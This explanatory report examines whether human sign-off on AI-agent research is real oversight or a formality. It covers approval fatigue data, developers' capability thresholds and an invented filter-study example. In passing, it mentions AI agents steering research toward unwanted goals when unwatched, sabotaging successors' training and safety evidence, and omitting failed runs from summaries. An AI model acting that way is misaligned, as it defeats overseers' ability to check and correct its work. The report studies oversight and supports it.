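# When humans only approve AI research: telling assistance from autonomous replacement

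## Research help, research replacement and the human who only approves

AI research, which companies usually call AI research and development or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The leading companies now hand a growing part of this work to the systems themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still have formal control, because they set goals and approve what the AI systems propose. Safety policies usually treat AI that helps researchers differently from AI that replaces them, so it matters whether a person's approval is a real decision or a formality at the end of research that AI has done alone.

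### What a research project consists of

A research project has six stages. First, someone chooses a question, such as whether stricter filtering of the training text would let a small language model learn as much with less computing power. Someone then designs the experiments, deciding which filters to compare, on how much text and with how many repeat runs. The third stage is writing the code, and the fourth is running it on a cluster of processors, where jobs crash and need restarting. The fifth is interpreting the results, which includes judging whether a difference between two filters is due to the filters or to chance in a single run. The last is deciding what to do next, such as dropping the idea, trying it at a larger scale or building it into the next model. Real projects go through these stages many times.

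The stages call for different skills, and companies often divide them between two jobs. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assign hypotheses, experimental design and the choice among research ideas to research scientists. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix bugs. Interpretation is harder to assign to one job, because it involves both routine work, such as reading a number off a chart, and judgment about whether to believe that number. Toner and colleagues list analysis of results among the engineering tasks but give the interpretation of unexpected results to the scientists.

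AI has advanced unevenly across the stages of research. According to Anthropic, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. The company compares this with how its employees gain responsibility, and delegation to AI has been expanding in the same order: newcomers get a defined task, more experienced colleagues get a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve work.

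### Two dangers

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability or effect at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around a model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases one of Anthropic's thresholds as AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained pace. Thresholds for AI research generally address two dangers, uplift and autonomous substitution.

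Uplift is the gain in speed or output that human researchers get from using AI while still doing the research themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Uplift is dangerous because it speeds up progress, which, as Toner and colleagues explain, leaves researchers, executives, policymakers and the public less time to notice and respond to a new capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Uplift is also limited by what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process cap the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even instantaneous coding can at most double the project's speed. As long as people must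 do some of the work, their number and working hours limit how fast the research can go.

Autonomous substitution is AI doing research work in place of humans, from start to accepted result. Human labor then no longer limits the pace of research, though computing power still does. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations at perhaps "double digits". A company with an AI system of their standard could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of systems could help design the next. Substitution also leaves people with less understanding of the work. Toner and colleagues expect a heavily automated research process to produce fewer outputs that humans can read, with less time to review them, making it harder for a company to identify and prevent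 harms from its own models. More speculatively, some participants in their workshop worried that AI systems with unwanted goals could turn the research process toward those goals once nobody was watching closely.

AI can greatly speed up a company's research while replacing little of what its researchers do. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators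 had found most informative. Conceivably, a laboratory could also do the opposite and hand every stage of its research to AI systems that work no faster than its former staff. It would then understand its research less without finishing it any sooner.

The line between the two dangers is hard to draw inside a single project. Toner and colleagues decline to draw it for anything short of full automation because, they argue, people and AI systems contribute in complicated mixtures. That is sensible for a survey of the field, but someone who has to decide whether a threshold applies has to draw the line.

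### Approval in name only

The mix of human and AI work that is hardest to classify is one in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) do the research and a person signs it off. Nominal approval is sign-off by a person who has the formal power to refuse but does not examine the work closely enough to use that power. A process has de facto autonomy if it would reach much the same result with software granting every human approval automatically.

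Nominal approval concerns what the reviewer does, while de facto autonomy concerns whether the research would have turned out the same without the reviewer, so either can occur without the other. A conscientious reviewer might study every proposal for a month and find nothing to correct. Her approval is real, but the month's research would have been the same without her. A careless reviewer whose approval is nominal might still change the result by refusing one request almost at random, if everything else depended on that experiment.

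Suppose that agents have compared two filters for training text and now want approval for the conclusion that the stricter filter is better. Three people could each be the human "in the loop" at this point:

- One researcher has directed every step. She picked the filters, fixed the number of runs and settled in advance how large a difference would convince her. The agents bring her numbers, and she draws the conclusion herself.
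- Another researcher left the design to the agents but reviews closely. He opens the code, checks that both models trained on equal amounts of text, and asks for a repeat run from a different random starting point. If the difference vanishes, he rejects the conclusion.
- A colleague of theirs reads the agents' two-sentence summary, finds it plausible and clicks "approve".

A company's records might contain the same entry for all three: a date, a name and the word "approved". The researcher who directs every step is getting help by any ordinary standard. The colleague who just clicks is harder to classify, and the speed of the approval doesn't settle the question by itself. The head of a university laboratory may put her name to a paper without having read any of the code behind it, yet few people would say her students have replaced her. She chose the topic, and she may know the field well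 enough to recognize an implausible result at a glance. Anyone who calls the clicking approver dispensable has to explain how that person differs from the laboratory head.

People can slide into nominal approval without deciding to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which a tool that asks permission before every command trains its users to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's tool for letting Claude write and run programs, approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with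 a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These figures need careful reading because the testers worked in an artificial environment, had nothing of their own at stake, and judged single commands rather than research findings. Anthropic also published the results to support its product decision to let an automated check replace permission requests by default. When Claude presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, so what a person is asked to approve, and how often, seems to make a large difference.

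Research has moved toward the same arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." The gain did not carry over cleanly to full-scale production models, so the project is weak evidence about how fast such agents would advance AI in general, but it is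 stronger evidence about the division of labor.

Outside such demonstrations, human reviewers are under pressure to keep up. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company concedes that this overstates the gain in productivity. It now calls human code review a new bottleneck, and it expects its engineers at some point to stop writing code and only review it. A company can clear such a bottleneck by improving review or by doing less of it, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push toward speed. By the company's account, a human remains involved throughout. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and works fully autonomously in none of what the company measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but the figures don't show outsiders how closely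 humans checked the work.

### The example project

An invented project makes the problem easier to handle. Its numbers are also invented, but they stay the same throughout the report.

On Monday, a researcher at an AI company writes one paragraph asking for a way to filter training text so that a small language model reaches its current test scores with less computing power. AI agents decide what to try, write the code, launch the experiments, read the results and choose the next round. The company's rules require human approval for every code change, every experiment launch and every conclusion that enters the project's record, and the researcher is the only approver. The totals for the week's approval requests are as follows.

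| What the agents submitted | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes (30,000 lines in all) | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| Experiment launches | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Conclusions | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 166 | 164 | 2 |

The researcher spends 180 minutes on the requests, or about 65 seconds each. The average code change is 250 lines long. The researcher approves nearly 99% of the requests, including every experiment and every conclusion.

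The case is meant to be arguable. The researcher supplied the goal, which many scientists would call the most valuable part of a project, and refused approval twice, so the week could fairly be described as one person doing the work of a team with very good tools. But it could also be objected that the agents made every choice between the opening paragraph and the six conclusions, and that 65 seconds is not long to review 250 lines of code or a scientific finding. The totals don't show which description is right, because they don't record whether a refusal prevented a serious error or only changed a file name, or whether the researcher can explain why the sixth conclusion follows from the experiments.

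The capability thresholds that developers have adopted might miss this week of work. A company with several hundred such projects could truthfully report that a human approved every step, and that report might keep it below a threshold that defines substitution as the absence of humans. It is also unclear what the researcher would have to do for the human contribution to count as meaningful. A standard that any signature satisfies would be useless, but requiring a human to read every line would classify much ordinary delegation as replacement and trigger costly safeguards where little has changed.

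## Whether a human approver changes the verdict of existing thresholds

Most thresholds for AI research apply equally whether or not a person approves everything, because developers define them by what a model can do or how fast AI is advancing. Human approval matters mainly where a company refers to "fully autonomous" research. Anthropic uses that phrase in its rules on what it must report, and OpenAI has used a similar one in public statements about its own work.

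METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects text from the published safety policies of twelve companies. Six of them list AI research among the threats they track: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies matters most because these companies train many of the most capable models.

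A threshold's wording determines what a company has to find out to tell whether it applies. If the threshold is about capability, the company has to find out what the system could do, whether or not anyone lets it. For the example project, that means whether the agents could have got from the opening paragraph to the six conclusions without the researcher. If the threshold is about use, the company has to look at how people actually employ the system, so it matters that the researcher answered 166 requests. If the threshold is about speed, the company has to find out how quickly AI is improving, and the project counts only for what its text filter adds to that pace.

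Human sign-off is a fact about how an AI system is used. It should therefore be able to hide autonomy when a threshold is defined by use but not, in principle, when it is defined by capability or speed. This is roughly right, although several thresholds combine these definitions, and sign-off makes no difference to whether some of the use-based thresholds are met.

### What a model can do

Anthropic's earlier criterion is the easiest case, because an AI system could meet it even if a human had to approve its work. In the change log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) summarizes the criterion as the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), made this a separate level from dramatic acceleration. Entry-level researchers usually work on problems that someone else has picked, and a senior colleague checks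 their results. An AI system can do everything the junior researcher did even if a person checks its results too.

Measurement was the harder problem. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the level, but conceded that ruling this out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A comprehensive rewrite of the policy took effect two weeks later.

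Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, 2026, has a threshold for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now the company assesses this only for AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic finds either that the pace of AI progress has doubled or that its models could completely take over the work of its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a comparable cost, meaning within a factor of five.

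The substitution test depends on what the models would be able to do, so keeping the staff on the payroll or their names on the approvals doesn't affect it. But the change from one junior researcher to the "entire set" matters for the human approver. That set includes the senior people who approve work and those who choose what to work on, so models would have to be able to do their jobs too. If an approver only clicks a button, a line of software could replace her, and her approval is no evidence that the company still needs her. If she regularly catches serious mistakes, the models would have to catch them as well.

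The opening paragraph of the example project is therefore a better defense than the 164 approvals. Someone had to decide that filtering training text was worth a week of computing, and Anthropic reports large gaps in its models' judgment about which goals to pursue. A company could run hundreds of such projects and still truthfully say its models cannot replace its whole research staff, because they cannot choose the projects.

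OpenAI's strictest level, Critical, is partly similar. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches it for AI self-improvement if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI defines the level by either of two signs, and the one meant to appear first is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Whether an agent has that level of skill doesn't depend on whether a supervisor approves its work.

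The words "fully automated" in the parenthesis could suggest a use wording, under which one remaining human would be enough to keep the model below the level. That reading is weak, because the sentence begins with "capable of" and the two signs supply the definition. OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks also counts against it. The Critical levels for biological weapons and for cyberattacks both contain the phrase "without human intervention", which is missing from the one for self-improvement. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on September 1, 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, explaining that, given the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI judged what Astra could do unguided, so the presence of supervisors did not keep it below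 the level. The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it after a security breach at a company that hosts AI models.

Google DeepMind sets separate levels for automating AI research and accelerating it. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is again a test of what the model can do. A team's work includes deciding what to try, so the bar is higher than replacing one junior member but far below replacing a whole research staff. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version 3.1, still has critical levels for machine learning research and describes critical levels in general as the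 minimum capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm. Verdicts on the 3.0 wording apply to version 3.1 to the extent that Google has left the two levels unchanged.

Human approval could still affect the verdict by distorting the evidence Google uses, even though the threshold concerns capability. For most dangers, outsiders might put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers do. Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into AI research, so it may rely on its own progress at accelerating that research, in addition to formal tests. That seems sensible, since hundreds of real projects are richer evidence than a benchmark. But humans take part in those projects, and if a company's records list every one as "human-approved", a reader could easily conclude that the agents have never done a team's work alone, when in fact nobody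 has let them try.

Public rules also tend to be worded in terms of capabilities. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define their risk tiers by model capabilities, though they may add other measures. California's Senate Bill 53 refers to whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

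OpenAI's more recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, relies on capability even more directly. It suggests shared industry thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Human approval doesn't affect a model's perplexity, so an approver can't change the verdict of a perplexity threshold. But such a threshold doesn't try to tell assistance from replacement, and perplexity gives no direct information about who is doing the research.

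### How fast progress goes

The other way to reach Anthropic's threshold is through speed. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough because, as Anthropic notes, twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

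In the company's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

To meet the full condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but AI was already contributing then, so the finding does not settle whether the company has met this condition. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research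 and/or engineering", as opposed to causes such as more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Human approval does not lower the measured rate of progress, but the clause about causes depends partly on how people and AI divide the work. Suppose that progress has doubled at a company with several hundred projects like the example. Its managers could argue that people still do the research, since a named person is responsible for every result, and that progress doubled because those people became more productive. This argument would be weak under Anthropic's wording, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to automation and counts automation of engineering alone. At the example company, agents wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, regardless of who approved them. Still,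 the wording lists "general productivity" among the other causes, and someone who wanted to avoid the threshold would probably cite it first.

OpenAI's second sign of the Critical level raises the same issue. The sign is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, and the faster pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model counts as the cause if a person approved every experiment. The natural reading is that it does if progress would have been much slower without it, and on that reading the person's approval doesn't change the verdict.

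In Google DeepMind's version 3.0, a model reached the acceleration level once people had used it to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than its historical rate. Any use with this effect counted, so a fully supervised assistant qualified as easily as an independent agent.

Requiring human approval does little to change whether a lab meets a threshold based on the speed of research progress, but these thresholds are also weak evidence of autonomy. None would apply to a laboratory whose AI systems do all the research at the pace of its former staff. When progress doubles, the speedup alone doesn't show whether agents are working alone or researchers have excellent tools.

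The quality of approval can still affect speed indirectly, because careful review takes time and may become the slow step. The researcher in the example spent 180 minutes on a week's output, which hardly delays anything. A company whose approvers only click is therefore more likely to reach a speed threshold than an otherwise similar company whose approvers read the code, unless careless review lets through mistakes that take more time to fix than it saves.

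### How people use a model

The part of Anthropic's policy that refers most plainly to how a model is used is its reporting requirement. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports assessing the dangers of its models every three to six months. These must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either from automated research or from sabotage by the models themselves. At a minimum, that includes any model the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

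Several hundred copies of the example project would surely be large-scale. Whether they would be fully autonomous depends on how much weight human approval is given. On an ordinary reading of "fully", they would not be, because a human approved 164 requests in each project and refused two. Having one approver per project would then remove the automatic duty to report. The broader duty would remain, because it depends on the risks a model could pose, but Anthropic would have to judge the size of those risks, so reporting would be a matter of discretion rather than a fixed rule.

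OpenAI's public language has the same weakness. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. That sentence would stay true if each project had one person clicking "approve", however little that person understood. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes the goal of finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". A person who reads two-sentence summaries and approves them is part of the loop. OpenAI is evidently worried about more than whether people are present, since it also warned, according to Business Today, that they might struggle to monitor or direct AI research and might lose practical control over it. These are statements of aims and fact rather than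 thresholds, but a threshold that copied their wording would be very easy to stay below.

Other thresholds worded in terms of use are much harder to avoid by having a human sign off. In Anthropic's policy, one entry in the column headed "Capability or usage threshold" covers AI systems that might carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where systems could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. A researcher who approves 250 lines of code in about a minute relies on the agents more heavily than one who reads the lines, so nominal approval makes this threshold more likely to apply.

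OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement, called High, also depends on how a model is used. A model reaches it when its impact equals that of giving each of the company's researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Because this definition assumes that a human researcher is still involved, a model can reach High even if people approve everything it does. But the definition doesn't distinguish a researcher with a very good assistant from one whose approval is a formality, since both get at least that much help.

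The claim about signatures therefore holds only for thresholds that require humans to be absent. A human's signature keeps autonomous AI work from meeting those thresholds. Thresholds based on heavy reliance on AI, or on a large effect of AI on output, can still be met, even though these are also facts about how AI is used.

### Approval and assistance

A rule can also explicitly require human involvement. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing setting out red lines for AI development. One of them covers self-copying and self-improvement, which no AI system "should be able to" carry out without "explicit human approval and assistance". It also applies when an AI system builds a new one that is at least about as capable.

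A click counts as explicit human approval because a person has to act to give it. The word "explicit" excludes a system that goes ahead when nobody objects within an hour, but an approver can still click without having read anything. In the example project, the researcher gave explicit approval 164 times in one week.

The scientists would have had no reason to include the word "assistance" unless it added something. On the loosest reading, it covers anything people supply that the system needs, including processors, electricity and the opening paragraph. Nearly every project would pass on that reading, so the word would distinguish few cases. A stricter reading requires a contribution to the research itself, such as suggesting a filter or finding the bug that made one filter look better. The totals for the example week don't show whether the researcher made such a contribution.

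On the strictest reading of "should be able to", the red line forbids an ability, so an AI system that could improve itself unaided would cross it even if people helped it every day. But "able" can also refer to permissions. A system that cannot start a training run without a person's password is in practice unable to do so, however skilled it is. On that interpretation, even a careless approver has some value, because she can refuse if she becomes alarmed, and a system without the password cannot simply proceed without her.

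The stricter readings of "assistance" seem closer to the purpose of a red line, because the loosest would permit almost anything. But the statement doesn't define the word, and a company in a dispute would have a strong incentive to choose the loosest reading. Proposals to define meaningful approval must address the same problem.

### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

One published criticism of OpenAI's Critical level is that it is too permissive and its signs are too vague to measure, which has little to do with whether a human signs off. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" is by definition better than the best human researchers, so on this view the early sign appears only when little time is left to act. The later sign requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, whereas Anthropic's threshold applies at a doubling. If "several" means six, the criticism's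 estimate is that roughly three years' worth of progress would occur before OpenAI's level applies. Six months at five times the pace is strictly two and a half years' worth, and any acceleration beforehand would add to it.

OpenAI's framework partly answers this criticism, although it was written before the criticism appeared. The High level is supposed to come before Critical, as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By then, OpenAI expects to need significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical would demand. However, the only safeguard it lists at High is stronger security, whereas at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The High level therefore gives warning but does not limit how far progress can accelerate before Critical.

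The complaint about measurement is that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months", and gives no method for deciding when two improvements are equivalent. The example of o1 and o3 helps a little, but someone would still have to judge whether a later pair of models is as far apart. The criticism also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, of how quickly the algorithms for initial training become more efficient. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range, even though this is one of the better-measured trends. Gains from later stages of training are harder to measure.

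This objection is serious, but it applies less to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would be easier to distinguish from a threefold uncertainty than Anthropic's doubling would. An earlier threshold requires detecting a smaller change, so asking for an earlier threshold partly conflicts with asking for a more measurable one.

The proposed remedy measures capability instead of speed, so human approval would not affect it. Development would stop once an independent body determined that METR's 50% time horizon had passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This threshold would require many test tasks that take people months, though, and such tasks are expensive to create. It would also measure success at set tasks, which leaves out the choice of what to work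 on.

When human approval is nominal, the permissiveness of the Critical level matters more than any loophole about signatures. Suppose a company's agents are as good as its typical researchers but no better, progress runs at three times the 2024 pace, and people approve every project without reading much. The research could be de facto autonomous throughout, yet neither sign of the Critical level would be present, so the company would not need to cite the approvals to argue that it was below that level.

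### Verdicts on the example project

A single week at one company can provide evidence that a threshold for a whole research staff, or for the pace of AI progress, applies, but it cannot show that it does. We can still say for each threshold whether the researcher's 164 approvals make a difference. The verdicts assume that the company in the example had adopted each threshold for itself.

| Threshold | Kind of wording | Verdict on the example project |
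|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, entry-level research (replaced in February 2026) | Capability | Evidence that the agents reach it, at least for this sort of project. Approval makes no difference. |
| Anthropic, substitution for all research staff | Capability | Not shown. A human chose the goal, which counts for more than the approvals. |
| Anthropic, doubled rate of progress | Speed, with a condition on the cause | One week cannot settle it. Approval leaves the speed unchanged and is a weak argument about the cause. |
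| Anthropic, reporting of "fully autonomous research" | Use | Does not apply on an ordinary reading, even to hundreds of such projects. Approval changes the verdict. |
| Anthropic, sabotage by relied-on systems | Use and capability | Depends on the agents' access and capacity for subterfuge. Quick approval is evidence of heavy reliance. |
| OpenAI, High | Use, measured by its effect | Evidence in favor, if other researchers get similar help. Approval makes no difference. |
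| OpenAI, Critical, early sign | Capability | Not shown, because nothing suggests superhuman skill. Approval makes no difference. |
| OpenAI, Critical, later sign | Speed, with a condition on the cause | One week cannot settle it. Approval makes no difference if "causing" means that progress would otherwise be much slower. |
| Google DeepMind, automation (version 3.0) | Capability | Some evidence in favor, but a team's work also includes choosing goals. Approval makes no difference, unless it distorts the evidence. |
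| Google DeepMind, acceleration (version 3.0) | Use and speed | One week cannot settle it. Approval makes no difference. |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 red line | Use or capability, depending on the reading | Not crossed while the filter serves only a small model. If it went into a successor to the agents, the clicks would satisfy "approval" and "assistance" would be in dispute. |

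## Recording who makes each research decision

In the verdicts on the example project, the researcher's opening paragraph mattered more than the 164 approvals, but the week's totals don't show how much else the researcher contributed. An assessor can find out by listing the decisions the project required and recording who proposed each one, who chose it over the alternatives, who checked it and who could reverse it.

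Often one party proposes the options and another chooses among them. If an agent suggests five filters and a researcher picks two, the agent proposed and the researcher chose. If the agent considers five, drops three and asks permission to test the other two, the agent did both. The researcher can still refuse, but never saw the three dropped filters, so this approval counts as checking rather than choosing.

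When someone reverses a decision, the record should include the time as well as a name. Cancelling an experiment two days after it starts wastes two days of computing that refusing it at the outset would have saved. If a researcher withdraws a conclusion on Friday, the agents may already have planned three more experiments around it.

The list for the example project has eight decisions. It follows the stages of research, but lists the hypothesis (what kind of text might be worth removing) separately from the question, and the conclusion (the claim that enters the project's record) separately from the interpretation of the numbers behind it.

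| Decision | Proposed by | Chosen by | Checked by | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: look for a better text filter | Researcher | Researcher | Nobody else | Researcher, at any time |
| Hypothesis: what kind of text to remove | Agents | Agents | Nobody directly | Researcher, by refusing the experiments that test it |
| Design: which filters to compare, on how much text | Agents | Agents | Nobody directly | Researcher, by refusing the experiments |
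| Code: 120 changes | Agents | Agents | Researcher (118 approved, 2 refused) | Researcher, by refusing a change or removing it later |
| Launch: 40 experiments | Agents | Agents | Researcher (all approved) | Researcher, at no cost only before the start |
| Interpretation: what the results mean | Agents | Agents | Nobody directly | Researcher, by refusing the conclusion |
| Conclusion: 6 claims for the record | Agents | Agents | Researcher (all approved) | Researcher, by refusing or correcting a claim |
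| Next step: what to try in the next round | Agents | Agents | Nobody directly | Researcher, by refusing the next experiments |

The researcher originated one of the eight decisions, checked three that the agents had made, and could have reversed all eight. A company would cite the last column to show it was in control, and a critic would dispute that by citing the first. The entry "nobody directly" appears four times because the company's rules require approval only for code, launches and conclusions. The researcher could infer the hypothesis from a launch request, but nobody asked whether the hypothesis was a good one.

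The one-in-eight count doesn't measure importance. The question may matter more than the other seven decisions together, because even an excellent search achieves nothing if the filter it looks for is useless. The opening paragraph might also contain more than a question. If it had suggested removing near-duplicate web pages, the researcher would share the credit for the hypothesis, so an assessor should keep the paragraph with the table. In Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, people also decided in advance what would count as success by writing the scoring rubric.

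A list like this also leaves things out. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that breaking a big research project into tasks leaves a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. Decisions not to do something are especially easy to miss. An agent that notices a strange result and doesn't investigate it has made a research decision, perhaps the most important of the week, without sending anyone a request. The researcher saw the 40 experiments the agents wanted to run, but not the ones they considered and dropped. An assessor could look for dropped experiments in the agents' working notes, if the company keeps them. Reading all the notes would be impractical, so it would make more sense to start from the six conclusions and ask which missing experiment could have overturned each.

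### Ten levels, then four functions

Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they began to share control of machines with computers. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines, set out ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard, they are roughly as follows:

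1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterward.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
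9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without any regard to the person.

The code, launches and conclusions of the example project are at level 5. The agents' other four decisions are nearer level 7 or 8, because the agents acted on them first and the researcher could learn of them only from later requests or by asking. Level 5 requires a person's approval but doesn't specify what they must know or do before giving it, so a decision is at level 5 whether the person approves it immediately or after studying the evidence for an hour.

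In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed a different weakness, that a single number covers several kinds of work. They separately rated the automation of gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. An air traffic control system, for example, could automate the gathering of radar data almost completely while human controllers still give pilots every instruction.

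For the six conclusions of the example project, the agents collected the scores, judged whether the differences were due to chance, drafted each conclusion and would act on it in the next round. The researcher took part only in the third function, by approving the conclusions, and relied on information from the first two, which the agents had performed alone. If the agents' summary left out a failed run, the researcher could not have noticed the omission even by reading the summary carefully. A researcher who opened the raw scores before approving would also be at level 5 for the decision, but would have much more evidence to base it on. It is therefore worth adding to the decision table, for every check, who gathered and analyzed the evidence that the checker saw.

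### Epoch AI's six levels

The scale now in use for AI research comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy by their tasks and skills, and economists use it to estimate how much of each job a technology might take over. The entry closest to an AI researcher's job begins with analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running things, includes watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong.

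Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic and others write the ratings as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The last column of this table applies them to one decision from the example project, how to interpret the results.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, in brief | What interpreting the results might look like |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used, or adds nothing | The researcher reads the scores alone. |
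| AL1 | Marginal: handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, with no change in who does the work or how | An AI system explains a statistical test. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | The system draws charts, and the researcher checks each one. |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the calls and fits the pieces together | The system suggests explanations, and the researcher decides which to believe. |
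| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output | The system delivers a finished interpretation, and the researcher approves it. |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | The system's interpretation goes straight into planning the next round. |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better rating methods, such as internal benchmarks. Epoch AI split a task in two when AI might plausibly automate the halves at very different times, and made finer divisions where the work calls for "taste", such as judging whether a training method deserves a larger trial. The same rule supports separate rows for the hypothesis and the code in the example project, since AI systems learned to write experiment code well before anyone trusted them to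 decide what the experiment should be about.

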